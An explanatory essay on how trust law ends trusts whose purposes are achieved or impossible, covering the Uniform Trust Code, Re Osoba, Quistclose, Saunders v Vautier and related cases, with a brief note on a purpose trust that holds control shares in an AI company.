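# How trust law ends a trust whose purpose is achieved or impossible, and what that offers for trusts holding advanced AI

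## What a trust is and how one can end

A trust is a way of holding property for someone else's benefit or for a purpose. One person, the settlor, puts property into the trust and sets out its purpose and terms. Another person, the trustee, holds the property and must use it only as those terms direct. A trust usually also has a beneficiary, who receives income, a house or, eventually, the capital, and who can sue if the trustee fails to provide it. Families use trusts to provide for children and surviving spouses, donors use them for charity, and businesses use them to hold shares and pensions.

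Unlike an ordinary gift, a trust splits ownership in two. The trustee has the legal title, so the trustee's name is on the land register or the share certificate, and the trustee can sell, lease, vote or sue. The beneficiary has the benefit, which lawyers call equitable title. In an example from CALI's *Modification and Termination of Trusts*, a chapter of an online law textbook, two trustees, Peter and Paul, convey their legal title to land to John, the only beneficiary. Because John now holds both titles, he owns the land outright and the trust ends, which lawyers call merger.

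The settlor has no part in that division and, having given the property away, normally has no more say over it than any other donor has over a gift. The main American text on the subject is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute that most states have enacted with changes of their own. Its official comment notes that the settlor of an irrevocable trust traditionally has "no continuing rights" over it, apart from joining the beneficiaries in an agreement to end it. Under the Code, a settlor may also ask a court to remove the trustee, or to enforce or modify a charitable trust. If one person signs the deed as agent and another supplies the property, the Code treats the person who supplied the property as the settlor.

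A settlor who wants more control has to keep it from the start, most simply by keeping a power to revoke. In most states a trust used to be irrevocable unless there was evidence that the settlor meant otherwise. The commissioners reversed that presumption, reasoning that a deed silent on the point was probably written by an amateur who wanted a substitute for a will. While a settlor of sound mind can still revoke the trust, the trustee owes duties only to the settlor, not yet to the beneficiaries. The hard questions about ending a trust arise when the settlor no longer has that power or never kept it.

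### Three kinds of trust and who can enforce them

A trustee's duty is worth little if nobody can enforce it in court, so the simplest way to tell trusts apart is by who can sue the trustee.

In a private trust, the beneficiaries can enforce the trust. They need not all be alive yet. A settlor may provide for unborn grandchildren, as long as they can be identified within the period the law allows.

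A charitable trust has no beneficiaries in this sense. It serves a purpose that the law counts as good for the community, such as relieving poverty, advancing education or religion, or promoting health. Under the Uniform Trust Code, receiving money from a charitable trust does not make someone its beneficiary. The state's attorney general enforces the trust for the public, and a person with a special interest in the trust may also enforce it. The Code lets the settlor enforce it too, which the older American rule did not allow.

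The remaining kind is the purpose trust, which has a noncharitable purpose and no beneficiaries. Standard examples are trusts that provide money to look after a dog or tend a grave. These trusts were unenforceable at common law because nobody had standing to hold the trustee to them. The Code gives that role to an enforcer, whom a court appoints if the deed names nobody. The enforcer has a beneficiary's rights to receive notices and give consents. The model text also stops anyone enforcing most such trusts after 21 years, but it puts the number in brackets so that states can choose another. The Maine Legislature's *Creation, Validity, Modification and Termination of Trust*, the chapter of state law that enacts these rules, leaves the limit out.

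Purpose trusts are now used for much larger things than the care of dogs and graves. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes a Delaware purpose trust set up to hold special shares in Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), those shares give the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's board. If the trust's purpose is achieved or becomes impossible, somebody will have to decide whether its control over the company should end and who should hold that control next.

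### The ways a trust ends

One sentence in section 410(a) of the Uniform Trust Code lists the usual ways a trust can end. Maine's version lists the same grounds in nearly the same words.

A trust ends when it expires under its own terms. If the deed gives land to a trustee to hold for B's benefit during B's life, the trust ends when B dies. The terms can instead set a date or a birthday, and can also give an independent person authority to end the trust.

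It ends if the settlor revokes it, where the settlor has that power.

A trust ends when "no purpose of the trust remains to be achieved". CALI gives the example of a parent who leaves money in trust to pay for the children's education. That purpose lasts until the last child finishes school, after which the trustee has nothing left to do, even if money remains in the account.

A trust also ends when its purposes have become "unlawful, contrary to public policy, or impossible to achieve". Under the Code, a settlor can create a trust only to the extent that its purposes are lawful, consistent with public policy and possible. Section 410(a) applies the same three tests later, when the law or the facts may have changed. A purpose is unlawful if, for instance, the trustee could carry it out only by committing a crime. If the trust is charitable, a court can usually redirect its property to a similar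 purpose instead, a power known as cy-près.

Under the section, a trust terminates "to the extent" that one of these things happens, so it can end in part. If a deed provides for a child's schooling and the upkeep of a house, the trust for the house can continue after the schooling ends.

Under sections 411 to 414, people can also act to end a trust. The beneficiaries may agree to end a private trust, with or without the settlor. A court may end a trust because of circumstances the settlor did not anticipate, and either a court or the trustee may end one that has become too small to be worth running.

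The authorities differ slightly on whether a trust ends when it runs out of money. CALI treats it as extinct once the trustee has spent everything. According to the comment on section 410, withdrawing the property does not end a trust, which continues, with nothing for the trustee to do, in case someone adds property later. The two statements are probably compatible, because a trustee who spends the fund as directed has usually achieved the trust's purpose, while a withdrawal may leave it unfulfilled.

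### Has it ended, who may say so, and who gets the property?

The ending of a trust raises three questions, each governed by different rules. The table sets them out for a trust with beneficiaries, using the model Code and Maine's enactment of it. A "material purpose" is an aim of the settlor important enough that American courts will not let the beneficiaries defeat it by ending the trust.

| What ends the trust | Who has to act | Who gets the property |
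|---|---|---|
| Its date or event arrives | Nobody | Whoever the terms name |
| Revocation | The settlor | Whoever the settlor chooses |
| No purpose remains, or the purpose is now impossible or unlawful | Section 410(a) names nobody | Whoever the terms name; failing that, generally the settlor or the settlor's successors |
| Agreement that includes the settlor | The settlor and all beneficiaries; in Maine, a court as well | Whoever the beneficiaries agree on |
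| Agreement without the settlor | All beneficiaries, and a court satisfied that no material purpose needs the trust to continue | Whoever the beneficiaries agree on |
| Circumstances the settlor did not anticipate | A court | Recipients consistent with the trust's purposes |
| Too little property to justify the cost | The trustee, if the trust is worth less than $100,000 (Maine's figure), or a court | Recipients consistent with the trust's purposes |

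The third row matters most for a trust that no longer has a reason to exist. Section 410(a) provides that such a trust "terminates", which suggests that no one has to act. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws confirms this reading by contrasting this ending with the others, "all of which require action by a court, trustee, or beneficiaries". Automatic termination works well enough when a trust ends on a set date, because the date is easy to check. But whether a purpose has been achieved is often a matter of judgment, so a trust could in principle be over while its trustee believes it is not. The Code lists who may ask a court to approve or disapprove an ending under the later sections, but it has no matching list for section 410(a).

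A trustee in doubt can ask a court for instructions, and the settlor can name someone to make the decision. But the settlor cannot take away the court's power to modify or terminate the trust under sections 410 to 416. The New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 111* reproduces the Code's list of rules that override anything in the deed, and the list includes this power.

The end of a trust's purpose does not by itself determine where the remaining property goes. Suppose one fund exists to care for a particular dog and another supports a charitable animal shelter. The dog dies and the shelter closes, and both funds have money left. Unless the deed provides otherwise, the dog's fund goes back to the settlor or the settlor's successors. The shelter's fund usually does not go back, and a court can direct it to a similar charitable use.

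When a trust ends, its property stays in the trustee's name until the trustee hands it over. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the trustee keeps the powers needed to pay what the trust owes and distribute the rest. The trustee must do this promptly but may hold back a reasonable reserve for debts, expenses and taxes. After a death that reserve can be large, and a tax audit can delay its release for several years. To avoid a stand-off, the trustee may send the beneficiaries a proposed distribution. A beneficiary who has had proper warning and does not object within 30 days loses the right to object.

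### How far should a settlor's wishes bind the living?

These rules reflect an old disagreement over the rights of the person who gave the property, called the settlor, and the rights of those meant to enjoy it. *The New Direction of American Trust Law*, an article in the Iowa Law Review, calls this the "central tension" of trust law. Lawyers often call the settlor's side dead-hand control.

In a New Jersey case that CALI reprints, an appeal court kept a trust in place even though the widow and both daughters of the man who created it wanted it to end. William Bonardi died in 2002 and left half of what remained of his estate in trust. His wife Donna was to have the income for life, and their two daughters were to have the capital afterwards. The trustee, a friend of his, could pay Donna some of the capital if her welfare required it, but the will made clear that Bonardi expected her largely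 to support herself. Donna said that she could work only part-time and needed more. In 2004 the daughters, then aged 20 and 18, gave up their share so that she could have the capital at once. The trial judge ended the trust, but the appeal court reversed that decision because Bonardi had meant to preserve the capital for his daughters, or for their children, and to keep it out of his wife's hands.

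One argument for following the settlor's wishes rests on ownership. Sitkoff (2018) writes in *Freedom of Disposition in American Succession Law* that American law has come to recognise the right to dispose of property at death, on one's own terms, as a distinct part of owning it. Beneficiaries have a claim only because the settlor chose to give, so they have little ground to complain about conditions on property that the settlor could have left to someone else. People also have more reason to save and to give if they can rely on others to carry out their wishes. The settlor may also know the family better than a judge does. Bonardi's trustee testified that Bonardi had worried about his wife's drinking, and the court noted that the daughters were young, lived with their mother and were presumably still under her influence. Holding the daughters to the will arguably protected them and any children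 they might have, who could not consent to anything.

But a settlor cannot foresee much and cannot be consulted after death. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, gives two examples of terms that seem sensible but can cause harm. A trust that must pay out income can disqualify a sick beneficiary from Medicaid, the American public health programme for people with low incomes, and a ban on selling a company's shares can prevent the trustee from selling them as the company fails. These problems get worse the longer a trust lasts. The traditional limit was the Rule Against Perpetuities, which restricts how far into the future an owner can tie up property, but many states have repealed or loosened it to allow trusts that last for centuries or for ever. *Curtailing Dead-Hand Control* (Waggoner 2010) reports that the American Law Institute, a body that publishes influential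 restatements of the law, declared that movement ill advised. Sitkoff also weighs the benefits to donors against the public risk of perpetuating inequality and concentrating economic and political power.

The case for putting living people's interests ahead of a dead settlor's wishes seems to grow stronger with time. Probably few people would save less because a court might alter their plans in two hundred years, and a settlor can know almost nothing about conditions by then. The Uniform Trust Code takes a middle course by letting the settlor's terms override most of its rules, but not the requirement that a trust be for the benefit of its beneficiaries. Newman (2005), in *The Intention of the Settlor Under the Uniform Trust Code*, judged this a reasonable balance but still expected the argument to continue.

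A trust whose purpose has been achieved should be easy to end, since the settlor gains nothing from having a trustee continue to guard the property. The dispute is then over who may decide that the purpose has been achieved. Beneficiaries who want the money have a reason to say it has been, while a trustee who earns a fee has a reason to find more work to do.

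## When a private trust's purpose is achieved or fails

Settlors often leave a trust's purpose unclear, so it can be hard to tell whether the trust has achieved it. When a private trust has money left and no obvious use for it, judges in effect ask four questions. What purpose did the settlor set? Is it something a person can finish, such as a degree, or something ongoing, such as supporting a widow? Has the trustee carried it out, or has it become impossible? Who gets the remaining money? Judges do not always take these questions one at a time, and the purpose they find usually determines who gets the money.

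### Is the purpose a limit or only a motive?

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Osoba v Osoba* (1978), usually called *Re Osoba*. Patrick Osoba made his will in Nigeria in 1960. He left his wife the rents from property in Lagos for her own maintenance, for the training of his daughter Abiola "up to University grade" and for the maintenance of his elderly mother. He also left her the residue of his estate, everything not otherwise given away, on trust for the same uses. His mother died before him and his wife died in 1970. Abiola studied pharmacy at university and, as far as the court could tell, had finished her training. The residue consisted of a house in London worth about £20,000.

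Anthony Osoba, a son from an earlier marriage, argued that his father had given the women only what those uses required. He said that since nobody needed the house for those uses any longer, it should pass as though his father's will didn't cover it. Anthony would then presumably receive a share. The lawyer representing Abiola's interests answered that the house had belonged outright to the women named in the will.

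Lord Justice Goff accepted that all the uses had ended. Anthony would have won if Osoba had meant them as limits, but the judges held that they were merely Osoba's motives for giving. Lord Justice Buckley reasoned that Osoba had given the whole fund, not "so much of the fund as will suffice" for a purpose. Osoba's mother had died too early to take anything, so his wife and Abiola became joint tenants, co-owners whose shares pass to the survivor. Abiola therefore owned the whole house, unless she or her mother had divided the ownership while both were alive.

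The idea goes back at least to *Re Sanderson's Trust* (1857), where a judge described a gift of a whole sum for a special purpose as an outright gift. Buckley also quoted a textbook on legacies. If someone leaves money to pay for a child's apprenticeship and the child never becomes an apprentice, the child keeps the money. Goff called this a principle rather than a rule of law, because the wording of a deed can show that the settlor did mean the purpose as a limit. The facts here helped Abiola. She was five when her father made the will, so he could have expected her training to use up a good part of the fund. The gift was also of residue, and people who leave the residue of an estate generally mean to dispose of all of it.

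A settlor who did not expect a surplus probably had no wish about who should have it. Wilde (2024), in *Collections for individuals generating surpluses*, argues that the courts fill this gap by presuming a gift, because a typical donor would probably have wanted that. Salmons (2025), in *Revisiting Re Osoba; Purposes, Motives and Resulting Trusts*, examines two rationales in *Re Osoba*, one based on how courts interpret the words of a gift and one based on expectation.

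Lawyers also disagree about what the beneficiary owns before the purpose is achieved or fails. The usual view is that the money belongs to the beneficiary from the start, free of any restriction. Wilde thinks that the trustee must spend it on the stated purpose until that purpose is finished or impossible, and that only the surplus is free. Under the usual view, a student could use tuition money to start a business, but under Wilde's the student could use only what was left once the purpose had ended.

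### Education ends, but support lasts for life

English lawyers often compare two older cases in which well-wishers had paid into a fund for particular people. In *Re Andrew's Trust* (1905), friends of a dead clergyman had collected money to educate his seven children. Some money was left when the children had grown up and finished school, and Mr Justice Kekewich held that they could divide it equally. He thought that education in the broadest sense was not over just because school was, and that even if it was over, education had only been the motive for the gift. Wilde finds the broad definition unconvincing. The only evidence about the appeal was that the money was for the children's expenses "solely in the matter of education", and not for equal division.

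In *Re Abbott Fund* (1900), subscribers had given money to support two poor women who were deaf and mute. After both women died, Mr Justice Stirling had to decide whether the remaining money belonged to their estates. There was no declaration of trust, so he inferred what the subscribers must have meant. He could not believe that they had wanted the women to be able to demand the whole fund, or creditors to be able to take it if the women went bankrupt. He thought it more likely that they had wanted trustees to decide how much to spend on the women and how. The surplus went back to the subscribers on a resulting trust, under which property that a trust no longer needs returns to whoever provided it.

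A child can finish school and live for another sixty years, so a surplus can still do the child some good. But people need support for as long as they live, so the purpose of supporting them ends only when they die. By then, the money can go only to their heirs or back to the donors.

Sir Robert Megarry, the judge who first heard *Re Osoba*, reasoned that the beneficiaries keep the surplus if they are still alive, but that it goes back to the donor if they are dead. J. E. Penner objected that trustees need to know what kind of trust they hold when they receive the money. Simon Gardner asked whether the answer would change if a beneficiary died between the trial and the appeal. Megarry's distinction also conflicts with *Barlow v Grant* (1684), in which a father had provided for his child's education and the child died before completing it. The court still treated the money as the child's,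 so it passed to the child's estate.

Gardner's own explanation is that the women in *Re Abbott Fund* needed protection, because someone might have exploited them if the whole fund had been theirs to spend. Wilde answers with the example of a father who leaves money for his disabled daughter's education. If she has moved from education into care by the time he dies, Gardner's approach would apparently prevent her from using the money for her care.

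Wilde instead asks who could receive a surplus. He thinks the donors should get the money back if the purpose lasts for the beneficiary's whole life and they have no reason to favour the beneficiary's heirs over themselves. The friends and strangers who gave to the Abbott fund had no such reason, but a father usually does not mind if money passes from his daughter to her family. Under Wilde's test, a trustee can usually work out the answer at the start, and the test fits the decided cases better than Megarry's line does. But it is a reconstruction, because Stirling did not mention the presumption of a gift.

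A resulting trust is also of little use when nobody can find the donors. After a road accident killed and injured Royal Marine cadets, the public gave money to a memorial fund, some of it anonymously. In *Re Gillingham Bus Disaster Fund* (1958), Mr Justice Harman held that the surplus still belonged to the donors. He ordered an inquiry to find them, and the trustees had to pay any unclaimed money into court. In a 1971 case about a police benevolent fund, Goff, then a trial judge, held instead that people who put coins in a collecting box give them up for good, so any surplus goes to the Crown as ownerless property. Wilde suggests that if the fund was for a particular person, anonymous donors would probably prefer that person's family to have it.

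### Money lent for one purpose only

All these funds had at least partly achieved their donors' purposes. In the House of Lords case *Barclays Bank v Quistclose Investments Ltd* (decided 1968, reported 1970), the purpose failed completely. Rolls Razor, a company run by John Bloom, had approved a dividend it could not afford. It owed Barclays £485,000 on an overdraft with a limit of £250,000. Quistclose Investments, which Bloom owned or controlled, lent it £209,719 8s. 6d., the exact amount of the dividend. Rolls Razor put the money in a separate account at Barclays and confirmed by letter that it would "only be used" to pay the dividend due on 24 July 1964.

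On 17 July the directors decided to put the company into liquidation, and the shareholders never received their dividend. Barclays then took the money to reduce the overdraft. Quistclose sued and won. Lord Wilberforce held that if Rolls Razor could use the money only for the dividend, it had to return the money once it could not pay the dividend. He described a primary trust to pay the shareholders and, if that failed, a secondary trust for the lender. Barclays had to respect the trust because it had known about the restriction when it received the cheque.

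The lender, Quistclose, would have been worse off if the purpose had succeeded. If Rolls Razor had paid the dividend a day before it collapsed, Quistclose would have had only an ordinary claim for repayment of its loan from a company that could not pay its debts.

Lord Millett later gave a simpler explanation in *Twinsectra v Yardley* (2002), and most courts now follow it. On his view, the money belongs to the lender throughout, but the borrower may use it for the agreed purpose. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal applied this view to a failed bond repayment in *China Life Trustees v China Energy Reserve and Chemicals Group* (2024). A corporate group owed one set of bondholders US$350 million but could raise only US$120 million, which it paid into a bank account in the name of one of its companies. The group then defaulted, and China Life, a creditor of that company under a different bond,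 tried to take the money.

China Life won in the lower courts. The Court of Appeal had looked for evidence that the payer meant to keep an interest in the money and found none. The Hong Kong Court of Final Appeal held that this was the wrong test. It is enough that the parties intended the money for one purpose only and did not intend the recipient to use it freely. The payer's interest then follows as a matter of law, even if nobody had thought about it. Nobody had expressly stated the restriction when making the payments, but the judges inferred it from the circumstances, and China Life lost. Lai and Sin (2025), commenting on the decision, wrote that the doctrine still seemed elusive.

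The relationship between the payer and the recipient probably does more than the wording to explain why Quistclose got its money back when the clergyman's friends did not. The friends wanted to help his children, and education was a way of doing so. Quistclose wanted the shareholders to have their dividend, and there was no sign that it meant to make a gift to Rolls Razor's other creditors. A word such as "only" cannot be the whole explanation, since the evidence in *Re Andrew's Trust* was that the money was "solely" for education.

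Some statements of purpose do not bind the recipient. In an Australian case, donors to an organisation that supported the arts had to give unconditionally to get a tax deduction, so they could state only a preference about where the money should go. The court held that there was no trust and that the organisation owned the money.

### One will and three possible owners

Suppose Helen's will leaves $300,000 "to my sister Ruth, to be used for my son Daniel's education" and everything else to her brother Mark. Ruth pays Daniel's fees and living costs until he graduates. She has $80,000 left, and the will has no provision for a surplus.

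Daniel can argue that his mother gave the whole $300,000 for his benefit and mentioned education only to explain why. On that reading, he is in the same position as Abiola Osoba and the $80,000 is his.

Mark can argue that Helen set the money aside only for education, and that this purpose was achieved when Daniel graduated. On that reading, the $80,000 would return to Helen's estate on a resulting trust, as the Abbott money returned to the subscribers, and Mark would receive it because Helen left him everything else.

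Ruth can argue that Helen gave her the money with a duty to pay for Daniel's education first, and that she keeps the rest because she has done that. English courts sometimes read gifts this way. In *Re Foord* (1922), for example, the will gave property absolutely to one person, who had to pay an annuity out of it. The judges in *Re Osoba* considered a similar reading in favour of the widow, but Goff rejected it. The same words, "to be used", governed all the purposes in that will, and he did not see how they could make an outright gift to one woman and only impose a duty towards another.

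Everyone agrees that Daniel has graduated and on what his education cost, so the only dispute is over what Helen meant by one phrase. An English court would probably favour Daniel, because his mother gave a whole sum and he is alive to enjoy it. His case is slightly weaker than Abiola's, though, because the money would pass to Mark under the will if Daniel lost, so a judge would not need to favour Daniel to avoid a gap in the will. An Oxford University Press model answer on a similar fund, for the education of a man's children, starts with *Re Osoba* but suggests that *Re Abbott Fund* may be the better comparison if the donor never meant to make an outright gift.

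Helen could have prevented the argument with a few more words. Mark would have the stronger claim if she had left "as much of $300,000 as Daniel's education requires", and Ruth would have it if she had left the money "to Ruth absolutely, provided that she pays for Daniel's education". The safest course would have been to name the person who should receive any surplus.

No one can make Daniel's argument if the trust has no beneficiary. Under the Uniform Trust Code, if Helen had left $300,000 for the care of her dog, a court could decide this was more than the dog needed and release the excess while the dog was still alive. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains that the excess ordinarily goes back on a resulting trust, so Mark would receive it under Helen's will. The Code has the same rule for other purpose trusts.

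### Why fulfilment can be hard to judge

If a court treats the purpose as a motive, it does not have to decide whether anyone has fulfilled it. Buckley was glad to avoid that question in *Re Osoba*. If the uses had been limits, he would have had to decide, without guidance from the will, how comfortably Osoba's wife and mother should live, and whether the wife could decide this herself as both trustee and beneficiary. The will also did not say how quickly to spend the capital, or whether Abiola's training came before her grandmother's keep, if the income did not cover everything.

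A trust with several purposes can also continue after its most obvious one is achieved. In *Estate of Brown*, a Vermont case that CALI reprints, the trust had paid for a family's children to go to college, but it still had to support their parents for life. Money left over after the children graduated may be needed for that support.

Even a single purpose can be vague. Goff did not decide what "up to University grade" meant, because Abiola had reached that stage on any likely reading. If she had just won a place at university, the judges might have had to decide whether "up to" included the degree. Kekewich's broad idea of education would be even harder to apply as a limit, since that kind of education might never end. A settlor can avoid this vagueness by choosing an event that is easy to check, such as the award of a bachelor's degree or a twenty-fifth birthday. But the trust may then end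 at the wrong time, for instance while a student who has been ill still needs another year.

Some purposes can also arise again after the trustee has achieved them. A graduate may need to retrain, or a couple whose children have all finished college may have another child. In *Davies v Hardwick* (1999), which Wilde discusses, many people had given money for a child's transplant operation. The operation went ahead and left a surplus, but the child was likely to have medical problems for life. The judge followed *Re Osoba* and held that the surplus belonged to the child, so it would be available for further treatment, as it would not have been if the trustees had returned it to the donors.

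## Saunders v Vautier: when the beneficiaries can end the trust themselves

The beneficiaries of an English private trust can sometimes end it if they all agree, even when its purpose is still unfulfilled. This rule is named after *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), a case in the High Court of Chancery.

Richard Wright died in March 1832 and left £2,000 of East India Company stock on trust for his great-nephew, Daniel Wright Vautier. The trustees were to save the dividends until Daniel was 25 and then give him everything. Daniel turned 21, then the age of majority, in March 1841. He was about to marry and wanted money to set himself up in business, so he asked for the stock at once.

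The relatives who shared the rest of Wright's estate opposed Daniel. They argued that Wright had given him nothing until he turned 25, so the stock would go to them if he died before then. Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, disagreed. Wright had told his trustees to set the stock aside for Daniel immediately, had let the dividends build up for him, and had named nobody to take the stock if he died young. The stock had therefore belonged to Daniel since Wright's death, and Wright had delayed only the handover. Lawyers call an interest like this vested, as opposed to a contingent interest, which depends on something happening first.

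Once the stock was Daniel's, he did not have to wait to receive it. Lord Langdale, another judge in the case, treated this as settled law. *The nature of Saunders v Vautier applications* (Wilde 2023) recounts his holding that a person with an "absolute indefeasible interest" can demand payment once they are old enough to give a valid receipt.

A small difference in wording can decide whether an interest is vested. The Alberta Law Reform Institute's *The Rule in Saunders v. Vautier*, a paper commissioned in 1969, compares two gifts. "To A $20,000 payable at 25" gives A a vested interest now and postpones only the payment, so A can claim the money on coming of age. "To A at 25 $20,000" normally gives A nothing until A turns 25.

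### Who has to agree

Later judges extended the rule from delayed payment to almost any term of a private trust, and from one beneficiary to several. The beneficiaries must all be adults of sound mind, they must all agree, and together they must be entitled to all of the property, so anyone who might receive some of it later has to join in. If so, they can take the property and divide it however they like.

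The beneficiaries do not have to show that the settlor's purpose has been achieved. In *Re Bowes* (1896), a will left £5,000 to plant trees for shelter on an estate. The owners thought this a poor use of the money, though they said they would accept the trees if they had to. Mr Justice North let them have the money instead. Nobody had planted the trees, but it was still possible to do so, so the purpose was neither achieved nor impossible.

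A settlor cannot avoid the rule just by forbidding the beneficiaries to use it. In *Stokes v Cheek* (1860), the testator directed the trustees to buy annuities for certain people and barred those people from taking the money instead. The judge let them take the money anyway, because they could have sold the annuities the next day.

The trustee's opinion does not count either. In *Re Johnston* (1894), a father had left money for his sons and told the trustees to invest it "very judiciously". Two of the sons had come of age and already used their interests as security for debts. Mr Justice Stirling thought the father had excellent reasons for trusting the trustees' judgment over his sons' and would have liked to uphold his choice, but held that the sons could have the money. Most beneficiaries never go to court, because they can ask the trustee directly. According to Wilde, a trustee who refuses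 improperly may have to pay legal costs.

The beneficiaries must be of sound mind, which raises the question of whether someone else can act for an adult who is not. *Re Tracey* (2016), reported by Queensland Judgments, was brought by the Public Trustee, a state official who managed money for such adults. He wanted to end trusts of which they were the only beneficiaries so that he could make better arrangements for them. Most of the judges held that state law let him do whatever the adults could have done themselves, except where a court had ordered the trust. Mr Justice Boddice dissented because the beneficiaries still lacked capacity even if someone else acted for them.

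### Dividing a £1 million trust

Suppose a will leaves £1 million on trust. Anne, who is 70, receives the income for life, which makes her the life tenant. When she dies, the capital goes in equal shares to her adult children, Ben and Clara, who are called the remaindermen. Ben and Clara already own their shares, and their ownership doesn't depend on outliving Anne.

The three of them can end the trust today. They could divide the money according to the value of each person's interest. If the fund earns 4 per cent, Anne receives £40,000 a year. If she is likely to live another 15 years, that income is worth about £445,000 today, with later payments discounted at the same 4 per cent rate. Ben and Clara would share the other £555,000, or about £277,500 each.

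The beneficiaries don't have to use that calculation. They could take a third each, or Anne could give up her share. The trustee cannot refuse to end the trust on the ground that Anne might live to 100 and run out of money, even if the settlor created it to prevent that.

Now suppose Clara is 15. She cannot give binding consent, so the family cannot end the whole trust. Anne and Ben are together entitled to all of Ben's half, so they may still be able to take it out, as long as this does not unfairly reduce the value of what remains.

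The possibility of future grandchildren can prevent the family from ending the trust for either half of the capital. Suppose again that Clara is an adult, but the will adds that if Ben or Clara dies before Anne, that person's share goes to his or her children. Neither has children yet, but either could have a child and die before Anne. That child would be entitled to half the capital, so the family cannot show that everyone with a possible interest has agreed.

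Clauses like this are common. The Alberta Law Reform Institute observed that when a trust had several beneficiaries, the people who might benefit were relatively rarely all adults, because settlors usually provide for the children of anyone who dies early. A sole adult beneficiary can therefore use the rule more easily than most families can.

### When a court can consent for someone

English judges could approve a compromise of a genuine dispute on behalf of a child, and for a time some got round this problem by calling an ordinary rearrangement of a trust a compromise even when nobody was disputing anything. The House of Lords stopped this in *Chapman v Chapman* (1954). The Manitoba Law Reform Commission's *The Rule in Saunders v. Vautier* (1975) reports that lawyers then searched trust deeds for an ambiguity that would let them start a "genuine" dispute and settle it.

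The problem had become urgent because taxes had risen steeply after the Second World War. Many old trusts paid all their income to one person, who lost much of it to tax. They kept the capital until that person died, and death duties then took a large share of it. A government committee recommended reform in 1957, and Parliament passed the Variation of Trusts Act in 1958.

Under the Act, a court can agree to change or end a trust on behalf of children, unborn people, those who lack capacity and those who can't yet be identified. For a child or an unborn person, the court must be satisfied that the arrangement benefits that person. In Anne's family, the adults might offer to set aside part of the £1 million for any grandchildren. The court would then have to decide whether a guaranteed sum now was better for a future grandchild than a small chance of half the capital later.

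The court consents only for people who cannot decide for themselves. If Clara is an adult and refuses, the judge cannot overrule her, however unreasonable she seems. The settlor, if alive, has a right to be heard but no veto. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission considered letting judges overrule a lone adult who was plainly being obstructive, but decided on balance to keep the unanimity requirement because that adult's interest is also a property right.

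A court has also used the Act to keep property from a beneficiary for longer. In *Re T's Settlement Trusts*, reported in 1964, a young woman was about to receive property at 21, as the settlor had intended, but her mother said she was too irresponsible to have it. Mr Justice Wilberforce agreed on the daughter's behalf, while she was still a minor, to keep the property in trust for her protection. His power to do so grew out of the rule that had let Daniel Vautier take his money early.

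### When the trustees choose who benefits

In a discretionary trust, the trustees choose which members of a group will receive money and how much. No member owns any of the fund until the trustees choose that person. Even so, *Re Smith* (1928) is authority that the members can end the trust together if they are all adults and nobody else can benefit. The trustees could have given the money only to members, so nobody else has grounds to object.

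This works for a trust for four named cousins. It is much harder to apply to a trust for a company's present and former employees and their relatives, like the one in *McPhail v Doulton* (1970). In that case, the House of Lords decided that a discretionary trust can be valid even if nobody can list all its members, as long as the trustees can tell whether any particular person belongs to the group. *Re Smith* dates from a time when lawyers thought a complete list was necessary. Without one, the people who want to end the trust can hardly prove that everyone has agreed, and a large group will usually include children anyway.

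### Charities can take the money early but cannot change its purpose

A charity can also use the rule if it is entitled to the whole of a fund. In *Wharton v Masterman* (1895), a will left money to pay annuities to several people. The trustees were to save any surplus income until the last annuitant died and then pay everything to named charities. The House of Lords held that the charities could have the surplus at once, because nobody else would ever be entitled to it.

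A charity can also bargain with other beneficiaries. In *Tod v Barton* (2002), a man had left a fund that would pay his son an annuity from the age of 65 and give the remainder to the Royal Society of Chemistry to advance education in the subject. The son and the society agreed that he would take a lump sum immediately and the society would take the rest. The judge upheld their agreement.

The law is less clear when the settlor has not chosen a charity. In *Re Jefferies* (1936), trustees were to select London hospitals after someone's death, and the judge would not let the attorney general claim the money for charity until that person died. In *Re Green's Will Trusts* (1985), a woman had left her estate to her long-missing son, with instructions to use it for animals if he had not claimed it by 2020. The judge in that case, however, accepted that the attorney general could end a delay of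 this kind.

Neither a charity nor the attorney general can use the rule to spend the money on a different purpose. The society in *Tod v Barton* still had to use its share to teach people about chemistry. In *How far does the rule in Saunders v Vautier apply to charitable trusts?* (2023), Wilde concludes that only about half of the rule applies to charities. They can override a delay and agree to a different amount, but they need the separate power of cy-près to change the purpose. His best evidence is that judges have long complained about having to keep useless charities going, which they would have had little reason to do if the attorney general could have redirected the money.

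A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the rule gives nobody the power to end it.

### Pension plans and investment funds

The highest courts of Canada and Australia have each held that people who seemed entitled to a whole fund did not meet the rule's conditions.

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Buschau et al. v. Rogers Communications Inc. et al* (2006) concerned an employer-funded pension plan that had closed to new employees, stopped receiving contributions and built up a surplus. Under its terms, any surplus would go to the remaining members if the plan ended, but they had no power to end it, so they tried to use *Saunders v Vautier*. A trial judge consented on behalf of 25 members whom nobody could find. An appeal court held that he had no power to do that, but was still willing to let the members end the trust if every member and everyone they had named to receive benefits agreed.

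The Supreme Court ruled against them. Justice Deschamps, writing for four of the seven judges, said that legislation already governed how pension plans end, so the members should go to the pensions regulator. According to an Ontario judgment reproduced by the legal research company Alexi, she also reasoned that the trust was inseparable from the plan and that the employer had a legitimate interest in continuing it. The other three judges reached the same result. In a passage that Alexi also reproduces, Justice Bastarache explained that the employer must cover any shortfall. If the members could end the plan whenever it had a surplus, they would take the gains and leave the employer with the risk.

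The court did not rule out using the rule for very small plans. York University's *Buschau v Rogers Communication* (2007), a commentary on the case, reads the decision as limiting trust law to situations where it fits the plan's documents, the legislation and social policy. That is a large change from *Re Bowes*, where the trust's purpose did not matter. The exception may be narrow, though, because the employer in *Buschau* still carried a risk, whereas the person who left £5,000 for trees in *Re Bowes* had died.

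The Australian case, *CPT Custodian Pty Ltd v Commissioner of State Revenue* (2005), was about land tax. Companies held units, which are like shares, in trusts that owned shopping centres. The state of Victoria taxed landowners, and its tax office argued that the unit holders owned the land. A lower court agreed in the case of an investor who held every unit, but the High Court of Australia held that even this investor was not an owner.

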